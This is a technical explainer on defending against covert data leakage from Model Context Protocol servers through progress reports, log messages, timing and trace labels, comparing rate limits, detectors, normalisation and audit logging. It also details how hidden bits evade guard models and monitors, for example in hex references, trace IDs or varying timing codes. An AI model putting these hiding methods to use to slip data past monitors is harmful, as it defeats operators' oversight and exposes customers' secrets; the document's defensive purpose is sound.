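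The rate limit has to be set according to how long the secret stays in use. At 128 bits a day, a 256-bit key could leak in two days, so the operator would have to replace it daily. An attacker would then have at most half of each key, and guessing the other 128 random bits isn't feasible. A 128-bit key could leak completely in one day at the same rate. Human passwords need a much lower limit because the missing part is easier to guess.

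Honest servers use up their budgets too, because the gateway counts how much data a message could hide and can't tell whether it hides any. The same budget has to apply to a server across users and days. If it reset with each conversation, the server could send more hidden data in the next one. The 2026 revision of the protocol has no sessions, so the gateway must keep these totals itself.

Stopping a message altogether can also make a system less reliable. Moskowitz and Kang discuss a payroll program that sends a request to a more secret part of the system to calculate someone's pay, then resets the hours worked. The secret part could hide data in the timing of its confirmation that it has finished. A proposed solution closes the channel by sending an empty reply immediately, but then the program can't determine whether its request arrived and may reset the hours too early. A host can discard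 progress reports with little risk of this sort, but hiding whether a call succeeded could cause an agent to repeat a payment or skip a step.

### What the protocol says about rate limits

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls for rate limiting, but mainly for purposes other than limiting a covert channel's capacity. Its current rules recommend that both parties limit the rate of progress reports "to prevent flooding", meaning more messages than the receiver can handle. The first version, from November 2024, contained the same sentence. The sentence sets no numerical limit, and a nearby rule leaves the frequency of reports up to the server.

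A rate limit that prevents flooding can be far too loose to prevent leakage. Most clients could handle ten short messages a second, but ten messages with 200 free characters each could carry more than 13,000 bits.

The Model Context Protocol recommends rate limiting log messages in two places. One recommendation is for servers, and the other is for all implementations, including clients. The latter appears under the security heading, beside advice to control access to logs, but the specification doesn't explain its purpose. Its placement suggests that the maintainers had security in mind, though they may have been concerned about flooding, which is also a security problem, rather than leakage. The only binding rule against leakage is the ban on sensitive content in log messages.

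These rules all use "should", which marks a recommendation in the specification, so no party is required to limit the rate of either kind of message. For progress reports, the recommendation covers both sides, but a malicious server can ignore any limit on its own output, so only a limit on the receiving side protects against it.

Some software limits the rate on the server's side. According to docs.rs' *pmcp 2.9.0*, the documentation for a Rust library, the progress reporter limits the rate of updates to prevent flooding and ignores reports that don't show an increase in progress. It exempts the final update from the limit so that the user sees the work finish. This is sensible for an honest server, but a gateway that copied the exemption would have to count the extra message in its capacity calculation and hold it until the end of the slot like any other.

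Deprecating protocol logging makes the rules less useful over time, because neither the recommended limits nor the ban on secrets clearly covers a local server's error stream. An operator who wants to limit that stream has to do so in the program that captures it.

### What the routing headers let a gateway count

The July 2026 revision makes it much easier to limit how often each customer calls each tool. Over HTTP, a client must now copy each request's method into a header called `Mcp-Method` and, for tool calls, the tool's name into `Mcp-Name`, so a counter for such a limit only has to read two headers. Model Context Protocol's *2243 http standardization*, the proposal that introduced the headers, explains that gateways previously had to decrypt each request and parse its whole body to find these details. It also found that 9 of 11 popular rate-limiting products could already work with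 HTTP headers. The Agentic AI Foundation says that in most cases it had seen, companies never wrote such rules under the old design.

The headers describe the client's request, but the Model Context Protocol requires no such header for the progress reports and log messages in the response stream. A gateway that reads only headers can detect that the client called `search_documents` once, but not how many progress reports the server sent or what they contained. The gateway has to decrypt the response and parse the stream to count the reports.

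The proposal says that notifications also need the `Mcp-Method` header. This requirement applies only to notifications that a client sends in its own HTTP request, not to those that a server sends. The final revision defines no client notifications over HTTP.

Counting requests still helps to limit leakage. If a gateway restricts the progress reports in each call to 30.8 bits and its header rule allows 20 calls an hour, those reports can carry at most 616 bits an hour, apart from what the timing of the calls adds. This bound requires both limits, because the per-call limit doesn't restrict the number of calls and the header rule applies regardless of what a response contains.

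Before the July revision, the Model Context Protocol did not require servers to check that headers and bodies matched. It therefore recommends that a gateway that enforces policy on these headers reject requests that use older protocol versions. Those versions are still common, so a gateway that does so could block much of its own traffic. The alternative is to keep parsing request bodies.

The gateway's timing rules can also conflict with the transport. Servers should ask proxies not to buffer a stream, but a gateway that batches messages has to ignore that request. It should also drop the server's keep-alive comments and send its own at fixed intervals, because forwarding the server's comments immediately would restore the timing channel that the slots restricted.

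Local servers that communicate over standard input and output have no HTTP headers, so the client or a wrapper around the server has to count both requests and notifications. The same program can apply the slots, the value limits and the budget.

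## Inspecting and rewriting message content

A gateway that counts a server's messages can also read and change them. This is usually called payload inspection, and it covers three operations that affect hidden data very differently. Validation checks whether a message fits its schema, a formal description of the fields and values it may contain. Detection searches the message for something suspicious, such as a password. Normalisation rewrites the message into a fixed form, removing variation that has no legitimate use.

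### One log message, three treatments

Take the contractor from the earlier example, who maintains a server that searches confidential contracts and may read its diagnostic logs but not the contracts. Suppose the server sends this invented log message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/message",
  "params": {
    "level": "warning",
    "logger": "search",
    "data": {
      "event": "slow_search",
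      "text": "Search for j.ortiz@example.com took longer than usual",
      "elapsed_ms": 4183,
      "ref": "7d1e90b3c4a85f26",
      "hint": "b"
    }
  }
}
```

The message is valid under the protocol's format, which lets `data` hold any JSON. The Model Context Protocol recommends validating all data fields but defines no fields inside `data`, so an operator who wants a useful check has to write a schema for each server. The schema might allow an event name from a list of 12, up to 200 characters of text, a whole number of milliseconds below 60,000 and a 16-digit hexadecimal reference. The gateway would then remove `hint`, which isn't in the schema, and pass everything else.

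The email address matches a standard pattern, so the gateway replaces it with a placeholder. The rest of the message looks innocent, because programs often label requests with random-looking strings and 4,183 milliseconds is an ordinary duration. But if the contractor has altered the server, the label's 16 hexadecimal digits could hold 64 bits of a contract, and four such messages could carry a 256-bit key.

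To normalise the message, the gateway builds a new one from the few facts that a log reader needs:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/message",
  "params": {
    "level": "warning",
    "logger": "contract-search",
    "data": { "event": "slow_search", "duration": "1-10 s", "ref": 1042 }
  }
}
```

| Part of the message | After validation | After detection | After normalisation |
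|---|---|---|---|
| `hint` | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Email address | Unchanged | Placeholder | Removed |
| Rest of the text | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removed |
| `elapsed_ms` | Unchanged | Unchanged | One of three ranges |
| `ref` | Unchanged | Unchanged | The gateway's own serial number |
| `level` and `logger` | Unchanged | Unchanged | Set by the gateway |
| `event` | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

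The server can still choose among 12 events and three ranges, which gives 36 possible messages. Each message sent carries at most 5.2 bits, not counting its timing, so sending a 256-bit key would take 50 messages.

A strict schema could set the same limit by accepting only those 36 messages. But unlike rewriting, it would make the gateway reject every message in the server's original format, and the operator would have no logs until the server's author changed the code.

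### Who must keep secrets out of logs

The email address in the example also violates the Model Context Protocol's binding ban on personal information, secrets and sensitive internal details in log messages. Only servers send log messages, so in practice whoever writes the server must follow this rule. Under the protocol, implementations "should" also monitor for sensitive content and control access to logs, but this is only a recommendation, so a client that copies a password into a shared log store breaks no binding rule.

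The wording is slightly inconsistent, since a separate list says only that servers "should" remove sensitive information. The ban on internal details also takes judgement to apply. For example, the specification's sample log message gives the host and port of a database that failed to respond. Most developers would consider this harmless, but it does describe an internal system.

The rule helps with honest servers, whose developers sometimes write login tokens to logs by accident, as Yan and colleagues found. A malicious server will ignore it. Hidden data breaks the rule too, but a client can enforce it only against secrets it recognises. The rule covers only log messages, so it doesn't apply to the text of a progress report.

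### What detectors can recognise

Pattern matching works best for secrets with a fixed format. The output guard in CASCADE, a defence for MCP, looks for five common credential formats and for words such as "token" and "password". Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own system, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. They had designed the guard for server responses, but their test data contained none, so the software ran it on the first 100 characters of each input. The guard blocked 27 requests, 23 of them harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.

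Narrower patterns cause fewer false alarms but miss more secrets. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for recording agent runs. At first, the system failed to redact a token in an application log in all ten test runs. After the developers repaired the test set, it redacted all 14 planted credentials in every run, along with three harmless strings. A later set of rules left the harmless strings alone but no longer matched one vendor's older keys. Those keys are plain UUIDs, a format that programs use for all kinds of identifiers, so a pattern that matches the keys would also match harmless identifiers.

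A defender can also plant canaries, which are invented credentials or records that have no legitimate reason to appear in a message. A match is therefore strong evidence of a leak. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) used planted credentials to test whether MCP servers gave access to files beyond what their purpose required. Exact matching was enough in 136 of the 150 confirmed cases, and the other 14 needed different evidence, such as changes to files.

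Finding no match is much weaker evidence than finding one. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) searched for their markers in plain text and after decoding several common encodings, including invisible characters. They note that their results hold only for leaks this search could find. The search would miss a server that used another encoding or revealed a fact about a record without copying the marker.

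Length limits stop bulk leaks but not short secrets. Statistical tests look for text too random to be ordinary language. The CASCADE guard, for example, flags long strings that resemble Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, if their entropy exceeds 4.5 bits per character. Entropy here measures how evenly a string uses its characters. A string of n characters has at most log₂ n bits per character, so the test can't flag anything shorter than 23 characters. Hexadecimal uses only 16 different characters and can't exceed four bits per character, so the reference in the example would pass at any length. A lower threshold would flag many legitimate handles and request states, which are often random by design.

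Language models can judge text that fits no pattern. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on whether they could tell if tool descriptions were safe. On their own, the models ranged in accuracy from 40% for Gemma 7B to 95% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. But hidden data is hard for even a better model to find, because the message may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, if a log line gives a search time of 4,183 milliseconds, no model can tell from that line alone whether the search actually took 4,190.

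Every detector here has the same limit, because a server can encode a secret in its choice among thousands of valid, innocuous messages. Comparing messages over time gives a defender more evidence. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) studies servers that behave well at first and then turn malicious, so that each response is valid on its own but the sequence is not. Its defence records a server's early behaviour and looks for a later change, so it wouldn't help against a server that had hidden data in its messages from the start.

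### How well gateways and guard models perform

The published results in which gateways and guard models look strong are for tasks other than detecting covert channels. The table lists attacks caught and false alarms in three evaluations from 2025 and 2026. The counts for MCP-Guard are calculated from its published percentages, which fit a test set of 432 malicious and 621 harmless items.

| System | Material tested | Attacks caught | False alarms |
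|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard, patterns only | Attack texts and harmless tool descriptions | 168 of 432 (39%) | 4 of 621 (0.6%) |
| MCP-Guard, all stages with GPT-4o-mini | The same | 430 of 432 (99.5%) | 40 of 621 (6.4%) |
| CASCADE without model review, counting referrals to a person | Prompts and tool calls | 3,297 of 3,479 (94.8%) | 178 of 1,521 (11.7%) |
| The same CASCADE run, counting only blocked requests | The same | 28 of 3,479 (0.8%) | 23 of 1,521 (1.5%) |
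| ShieldNet | Decrypted network traffic from tools | F1 score of 0.995 | 0.8% |

MCP-Guard is a proxy that checks messages against patterns, then with a trained classifier, and finally with a language model. The later stages catch almost everything the patterns miss, but with ten times as many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, the proxy would wrongly flag about 64,000 of every million legitimate notifications.

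The two CASCADE rows describe the same run. The system can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person, and it referred 68.5% of all requests. Its apparent accuracy therefore depends on whether a referral counts as a detection. Adding a local language model to review some of the referrals led the system to block 1,492 of them, of which 1,443 were malicious. Each review took about 2.5 seconds.

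Templates in the test data also lowered the measured false-alarm rate. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş placed about two-thirds of their samples inside one of five fixed templates. The same harmless texts caused false alarms 21.2% of the time without a template and 3.2% with one. They also examined six other MCP defences and found a usable false-alarm rate for only three. One of these, the system in *MCPShield* (2026), was tested on 76 malicious servers and wrongly refused between 2.35% and 29.41% of harmless servers, depending on the model that ran it. Another raised the false-alarm rate to 21.6% and cut the share of tasks that agents completed from 93.5% to 78.4%.

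Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, tested a harder case by putting malicious code into real tools while leaving the descriptions, inputs and outputs looking normal. Judges that read only inputs and outputs almost never caught it. One such judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 0.027, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. ShieldNet instead reads the network traffic a tool produces while it runs. Without decryption, its false-alarm rate per tool rose from 2.2% to 89.6%, because encrypted traffic from benign agents looked like data theft.

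ShieldNet's near-perfect score may overstate how well it detects attacks. Every malicious script also sent a harmless signal, such as a ping, so that the researchers could confirm the script had run. Their published example of the model's input includes pings, so the model may have learned to recognise the signal as well as the attack.

None of these evaluations reports a result for progress reports, log notifications or change notices, so the false-alarm rate of these products on ordinary notifications is unknown. MCP-Guard's harmless samples are all tool descriptions, CASCADE's data contains no server responses, and ShieldNet reads traffic between a tool and the network. *Can LLM Infer Risk Information From MCP Server System Logs?* (2025) includes covert channels among its risks, but its sample log for that risk comes from an operating system and shows someone logging in remotely and creating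 a file on a web server. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends treating all data from servers as untrusted, but the examples it lists are definitions, resources, prompts, requests for input and tool responses, and don't include notifications.

### What normalisation achieves and costs

Normalisation doesn't require the gateway to recognise hidden data, because it applies the same rules to every message. In the example, the gateway replaced the reference without determining whether its digits encoded anything. The limit of 5.2 bits depends only on how many different messages can leave the gateway, so it holds for any encoding, including unknown ones.

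A gateway can normalise some parts of a message without losing any meaning. The five fields under `data` could appear in 120 different orders, enough to carry 6.9 bits, and no program should depend on the order. The gateway can sort these fields, standardise the spacing and write each number in one way. It can also replace a value the server reports with its own measurement, for instance by timing the search itself and discarding `elapsed_ms`. The server could then affect the duration only by delaying its reply.

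Normalising messages further makes logs less useful. An engineer reading the normalised message knows that a search was slow but not which one or why. A fixed list of events works for familiar problems, but a new kind of failure would appear only as "other", which is when the original text would help most. An operator can keep the originals in a separate store for people who are already allowed to read the contracts. The contractor would see only the normalised version and would have to ask someone with access to the originals for help with an unusual fault.

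The official PHP library already narrows log messages slightly. According to the Model Context Protocol, it sends the client only a message's free text and drops any structured context that the developer attached. But the library runs on the server, so a malicious server author could avoid using it.

Tool results are much harder to normalise because the model needs their content. For document searches, the server could return only document numbers, and the gateway could sort them and fetch the text from a trusted copy. The server would lose control over the wording but could still choose which documents to return. A choice of up to three documents from 1,000 carries about 27 bits, although irrelevant results might make a user suspicious. This approach doesn't work for tools that write new text, such as summaries. A second model could paraphrase a summary, which would probably destroy data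 hidden in word choice, but the paraphrase might introduce errors and would still carry any data hidden in the choice of facts.

Another defence that doesn't require recognising hidden data is to keep secrets from the code that could leak them. Aun and colleagues built a system that runs each tool call in fresh copies of the tool, gives each copy only the data that its destination may see, and discards the copies after the call. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while under other defences 5.9–74.5% of runs leaked. Calls that needed only one copy took 10–49 milliseconds.

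One of their tests measured a covert channel that no content filter could have caught. A tool sent an invoice to a text-recognition service only when the next bit of a 64-bit secret was 1. The service was allowed to have the invoice, and nothing in the request was suspicious. The service recovered all 64 bits in 64 calls when the system created copies according to which services the tool contacted, but none when it created them from a list declared in advance.

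The guarantee doesn't cover timing, and the system can't copy a remote server. The researchers measured leaks in tools' outgoing web requests, not in notifications to a client. The same principle could still protect notifications, because a server copy that has never held a secret can't hide it in a log line.

### Host, gateway or outbound proxy

Inspection and rewriting work only if they happen before the unauthorised person sees the message. In the contractor's case, the host must normalise log messages before copying them to the store. A gateway that cleans messages on their way to the model would not help if the server also wrote the originals to an error stream that the store collects.

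The host has the most context, including the user's request and which server supplied each piece of data, so it can enforce rules about where data may go without having to detect suspicious text. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested agents connected to several servers and found that data moved between servers against policy at rates of 11.5–41.3% across five models. A guard in the software that coordinates the agent's tools reduced these transfers by tracking sensitive data, but it was tested only in a pilot with one model. Host-based checks also have to be built separately into each AI application.

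A gateway can apply the same rules to many hosts and compare a server's behaviour across them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends scanning every tool response at the gateway for personal data, credentials and confidential material, then redacting it, blocking it or raising an alert. The paper sets a design goal of keeping the delay too short for users to notice, but gives no detailed measurements of the overhead. A gateway usually doesn't have the full conversation, and because it reads every message in plain text, it is a valuable target for an attacker.

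An outbound proxy controls connections from the organisation's computers to outside addresses. Messages between a local server and its client don't pass through it, but it can stop the server from contacting an unapproved address. Aun and colleagues generated 91 malicious tool variants with a language model. A list of approved destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's host and none of the 20 that sent it to an approved one. In a separate test, MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta unrelated to MCP-Guard, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host. But a tool that kept confidential documents from earlier calls and added them to its next permitted request leaked them in every trial. A proxy that also decrypts and reads outbound requests could catch such documents if the tool copies them in plain form.

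The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends inspection at more than one of these places. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) advises organisations to treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if they have already vetted the tool. It recommends checking the output's length, scanning it for disallowed keywords, limiting its rate, applying rules specific to the application, and logging and inspecting the output before passing it to the next tool. For outbound connections, the agency recommends a filtering proxy or a data loss prevention product, which scans outgoing data for sensitive content. It also recommends restricting these connections to specific web addresses and access methods.

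Most of the advice on output filtering concerns hidden instructions that could redirect an agent, so only part of it applies to hidden data. Length checks and rate limits reduce how much data a covert channel can carry, but keyword scanning doesn't detect an encoded secret. The agency doesn't recommend normalisation. It warns that security proxies designed for MCP "remain limited and are still maturing" and urges caution in using them with sensitive data. Ordinary outbound proxies are more established, so an operator can deploy one now and test an MCP gateway on less sensitive servers first.

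## Auditing server messages

Even if a gateway rewrites every message, the server still has some choice in what it sends and can use that choice to hide data. Auditing means keeping a record of messages so that someone can later find a leak and put an upper limit on its size. An auditor can compare thousands of messages without the millisecond deadline of a gateway that blocks them live. But the data has already leaked by the time the auditor finds the problem, so the response is limited to replacing the keys, warning the customers, removing the server and working out how much data to assume lost.

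### What a useful record holds

The content of a covert message may look innocent, so the circumstances of its arrival matter at least as much. A record of one progress report might look like this:

| Field | Example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Received 09:14:07.312, passed on 09:14:10.000 | The recorder's own clock |
| Server | `contract-search`, with a hash of its program file | The host's configuration |
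| Customer | Customer 17 | The login behind the request |
| Request | Request 7 from client 3 | The request that the client sent |
| Type | Progress report | The message's method name |
| Size | 214 bytes | The recorder's measurement |
| Content | 400 of 1,200, plus a hash of the text | The message |
| Treatment | Gateway removed the text; host showed the bar to the user only | The gateway and the host |

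The record needs both the time a message arrives at the gateway, which the server controls, and the time the gateway releases it, which may be the only time an outsider sees. An auditor also needs to know what the gateway changed in the message, because an outsider may see only the changed version.

The recorder should not take the server's name from the message, because the Model Context Protocol doesn't verify the name a server gives itself in a result and advises against relying on it for security decisions. For a remote server, the recorder can use the web address and certificate instead.

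Linking a message to its request also takes some care, because a request ID only has to differ from those of the client's other open requests and can be reused later. A progress report carries its token, and a change notice must carry its subscription ID, but the Model Context Protocol reserves no metadata key that ties a log message to its request. Over HTTP, the recorder can identify the request from the stream on which the log message arrives, provided it records the stream at the time. A local server writes everything to one output, so if two open requests have both asked for logs, the recorder may be unable to tell which request a log message belongs to.

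### Who should write the record

A suspect server can omit, alter or misdate entries in its own log, and the log messages it sends over MCP are no more reliable. The client or a gateway should therefore write the audit record. For a local server, a wrapper around the server can replace the gateway. Only the host can record whether it showed a message to the user, gave it to the model or discarded it.

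The server's own log is still worth collecting to compare with the client's record. If it lists three progress reports for a call and the client received five, the mismatch should be investigated. The operator also needs the access log of any database behind the server, since neither the client nor the gateway can observe what the server read before it replied. Without that log, an auditor can't establish whether the server had the secret.

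Records also need protection from later changes. Shen and colleagues recommend tamper-proof storage and cryptographic signatures. A common method is to include in each record a hash of the previous record. Anyone who alters an old record must then recalculate the hashes in all later records, and a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would expose the change.

### What the security guidance found

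In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA reports that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational metadata. It attributes this to the specification, which gives basic guidance on logging and leaves audit requirements to developers. The agency doesn't say how many implementations it examined, so "many" is its judgement.

The NSA recommends logging every tool and model invocation with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The logs should make sequences of actions traceable across sessions and include source information from HTTP headers where available. The agency also recommends software that detects malformed or repeated requests and authorisation failures, and sends its records to the organisation's existing security monitoring. It warns that incident response is much harder without such logs, especially where several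 customers share a system.

In its guide, the Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes two threats. "Invisible agent activity" covers agents or servers that imitate valid workflows while doing something unauthorised, and "lack of observability" covers logging too limited to reveal it. The Coalition recommends that host, client and server each be able to log which tools the agent chose, with which parameters and in response to which prompt. A gateway can do this centrally, so developers don't have to build it into every component. The Coalition also recommends unalterable records of who requested an action and how they were authorised.

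Shen and colleagues likewise describe MCP as having no built-in audit trail. They compared five security tools with their list of 38 threats and found that none covered invisible agent activity. That judgment is strict, since two of the five are proxies that monitor traffic, but a proxy can monitor traffic without keeping a usable record of it.

This guidance mostly covers what agents do. An operator who followed the NSA's list exactly would record each call's parameters and a hash of its result, but not necessarily the time of each progress report. The Coalition for Secure AI says to log all interactions with tools, which is broad enough to include notifications, though it doesn't name them.

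Both guides predate the July 2026 specification. The coalition's guide, dated 8 January, analyses the 2025 revisions and describes every connection as a stateful session. The advice on what to log still applies, but an operator can no longer rely on a session ID to group the entries. Anyone using either guide as a checklist should look for a newer edition first.

### Joining records without a session

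An auditor needs a replacement for the old session ID. A local server's process won't work, because the Model Context Protocol now advises clients not to start and stop the process with each conversation. Request IDs won't work either, because the client repeats a request under a new ID if a stream breaks or the server asks for input, so one search can leave several log entries that appear unrelated.

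Trace context, the labels that monitoring software uses to follow a request between programs, fills part of this gap. The main label, `traceparent`, goes in a request's metadata. The specification gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits are the version. The next 32 are the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole task, and the next 16 identify the current step. The last two hold flags, one of which indicates whether the caller is probably recording the trace.

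Suppose the host starts a trace when the employee asks for the travel policy. The client puts the trace label in its search request, and the gateway copies the trace ID into its records. When the server queries the document database, it passes on the same trace ID with a new step ID. An auditor can later search all the logs for the trace ID and reconstruct the chain from the employee's question to the database query.

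MCP's maintainers adopted label names that some implementations already used. According to their Model Context Protocol proposal, traces and log matching would have broken if developers had each invented a name for the same label. OpenTelemetry supplies names for the fields in the records themselves, including the method, the protocol version and a session ID. The session ID has no counterpart in the new protocol. OpenTelemetry's names may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI and MCP conventions into a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

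Client and server produce separate traces by default, and a developer has to link them, according to Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for AI applications. The official Ruby library passes the labels through unchanged but leaves the connection to OpenTelemetry to the developer, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. Gateways can help. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes one, ContextForge, that starts a record for every HTTP request it handles, whether or not the server takes part.

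Auditors will have to handle connections that use the 2025 protocol alongside those that use the revision for some time. According to the Model Context Protocol, even the new version of the official TypeScript library uses the 2025 protocol unless a developer opts into the revision. An operator who controls the host can avoid most of this difficulty by giving each user's task an ID and writing it into every record.

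### When a server omits or falsifies trace values

The client can record what a server sent without the server's cooperation, because it already has the trace ID from its own request. However, an uncooperative server can break the trace beyond itself. Under *Trace Context*, the W3C specification for passing trace IDs between programs, a program that receives no valid `traceparent` starts a new trace. If the server doesn't pass the trace ID on, its database queries appear in the logs as unrelated work.

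A false label is worse than a missing one because it can mislead an auditor. A server could attach customer A's trace ID to a query for customer B's records, and the auditor would find the query filed under customer A. The server could also clear the recording flag, and a database that follows the flag might then keep no trace. W3C warns that malicious callers can make monitoring data unusable by forging matching trace IDs. Auditors can defend against false labels by checking every label from the server against the database's own log of logins, queries and times. Security logging should also keep every message, whatever the recording flag is set to.

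Trace labels give a server more room to hide data. A step ID is supposed to look random and has 16 hexadecimal digits, so a server that chooses its own can put 64 bits in each one. A companion field, `tracestate`, allows values of up to 256 characters from a set of 93, which gives about 1,670 bits, enough for six 256-bit keys. W3C forbids personal or sensitive information in both fields, but a malicious server would ignore that. A gateway can replace the server's IDs with its own, keep a private table that matches the two, and delete `tracestate`, though deleting it may break other monitoring systems that rely on it.

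The maintainers now recommend OpenTelemetry in place of MCP's log messages. This matters more as a result, because a server can send OpenTelemetry records directly to a collector, bypassing both client and gateway. The operator should route those records through a checkpoint too, and label them as server-reported.

### A pattern that appears only over a week

The contractor in the earlier example maintains a contract-search server and can read its diagnostic timings but not the contracts. The company that runs the server has 40 customers, and the contractor wants to know which of them plan to cancel. The figures in this example are invented.

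Each customer's agents run 250 searches in a week, or 10,000 across all customers. In each search, the server sends two progress reports about two seconds apart. The pauses have a standard deviation of half a second and all fall between 0.5 and 3.5 seconds, so nobody looking at a single search would see anything odd.

At the end of the week, an auditor groups the pauses by customer. The average is about 1.8 seconds for 22 customers and about 2.2 for the other 18. An average of 250 pauses should vary by only about 0.03 seconds by chance, so a difference of 0.4 seconds needs another explanation. Someone guessing a customer's group from a single search would be right only about two times in three.

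Some customers' searches may be slower for many innocent reasons. These customers may have more documents, search at busier hours or use a different copy of the database. They may pay for a lower level of service, or have made most of their searches after a software update. The auditor should compare searches that match in all these respects. If the difference in speed disappears, one of these factors probably explains it.

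To test whether a server's timing depends on a secret, the operator can invent two customers whose files are identical except that one records a plan to cancel. The operator searches for both customers, then swaps the plans and searches again. If the server pauses longer for whichever customer plans to cancel, its timing depends on that secret. This doesn't prove intent, because an honest server might be slower whenever it has to open a cancellation notice.

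The records also provide an upper limit on how much could have leaked. The visible pattern gives one bit per customer, or 40 bits for the week. The same pauses might also contain a finer code. If the contractor can time them to a tenth of a second, each pause has about 30 possible values and can carry at most 4.9 bits, so 10,000 pauses can carry no more than about 49,000 bits. The actual amount could be anything below that, including zero.

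The upper limit of 49,000 bits is the more dependable result because it would hold even if the auditor found nothing. A careful sender could avoid detection by changing the code from call to call on a schedule known to the receiver, so that every customer's average came out the same.

Searching for patterns also produces false leads. An auditor who checks ten features on each of 200 servers makes 2,000 comparisons. If chance alone would cross the threshold in one comparison out of a thousand, about two honest servers would look suspicious. Checking whether the pattern recurs the following week would clear most of them.

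### The risks of the log store

Full logs copy the secrets they are supposed to protect and expose them to anyone who can read the logs. Following the NSA's advice to record exact parameters would preserve any password that a model put into a tool call. Some servers also already log login tokens by accident.

The log store can also complete a covert channel. In the example, the contractor could recover the signal from precise arrival times, even if all the text were removed from the records. The contractor should see only rounded times, or none, and the exact times should go to an auditor who has no part in maintaining the server.

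Storing hashes instead of messages protects the content but leaves auditors with much less evidence. An auditor can confirm that a message matches a known copy, but cannot read it, search it for a customer's name or study its wording. Ordinary hashes also do not protect short messages. If a message is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, anyone who sees its hash can hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the people who can read the hashes do not have the key.

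Redaction keeps more of the message readable but leaves hidden data in place, which is equally useful to an auditor and an accomplice with access to the store. It can also destroy evidence. For example, if the server was signalling through its choice of email address, redacting the address removes the signal.

Restricting who can read stored messages preserves the most evidence. The operator can encrypt message content, require a second person's approval to open it and log each time someone does. But administrators and anyone who steals the key can still read the messages, and a large store of readable messages is an attractive target for attackers.

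Deleting records sooner reduces what a thief can take, but an auditor needs records from a long period to detect a slow leak. If the difference in the example had been 0.1 seconds instead of 0.4, the auditor would have needed 16 times as many searches for the same certainty. That would take 16 weeks of records, more than a store that deletes everything after 30 days would ever hold.

The best compromise is probably to keep different fields for different periods. The operator might keep message content for 30 days, and only for servers that handle secrets. Times, sizes and numerical values take up much less space, so the operator could keep them for a year under tight access. At 300 bytes a record, a million messages a day would take up about 110 gigabytes a year. After the year, the operator could keep only weekly averages for each server and customer, which would still reveal a steady difference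 in timing. However, if a leak through wording was discovered six months later, the text needed to reconstruct it would be gone.
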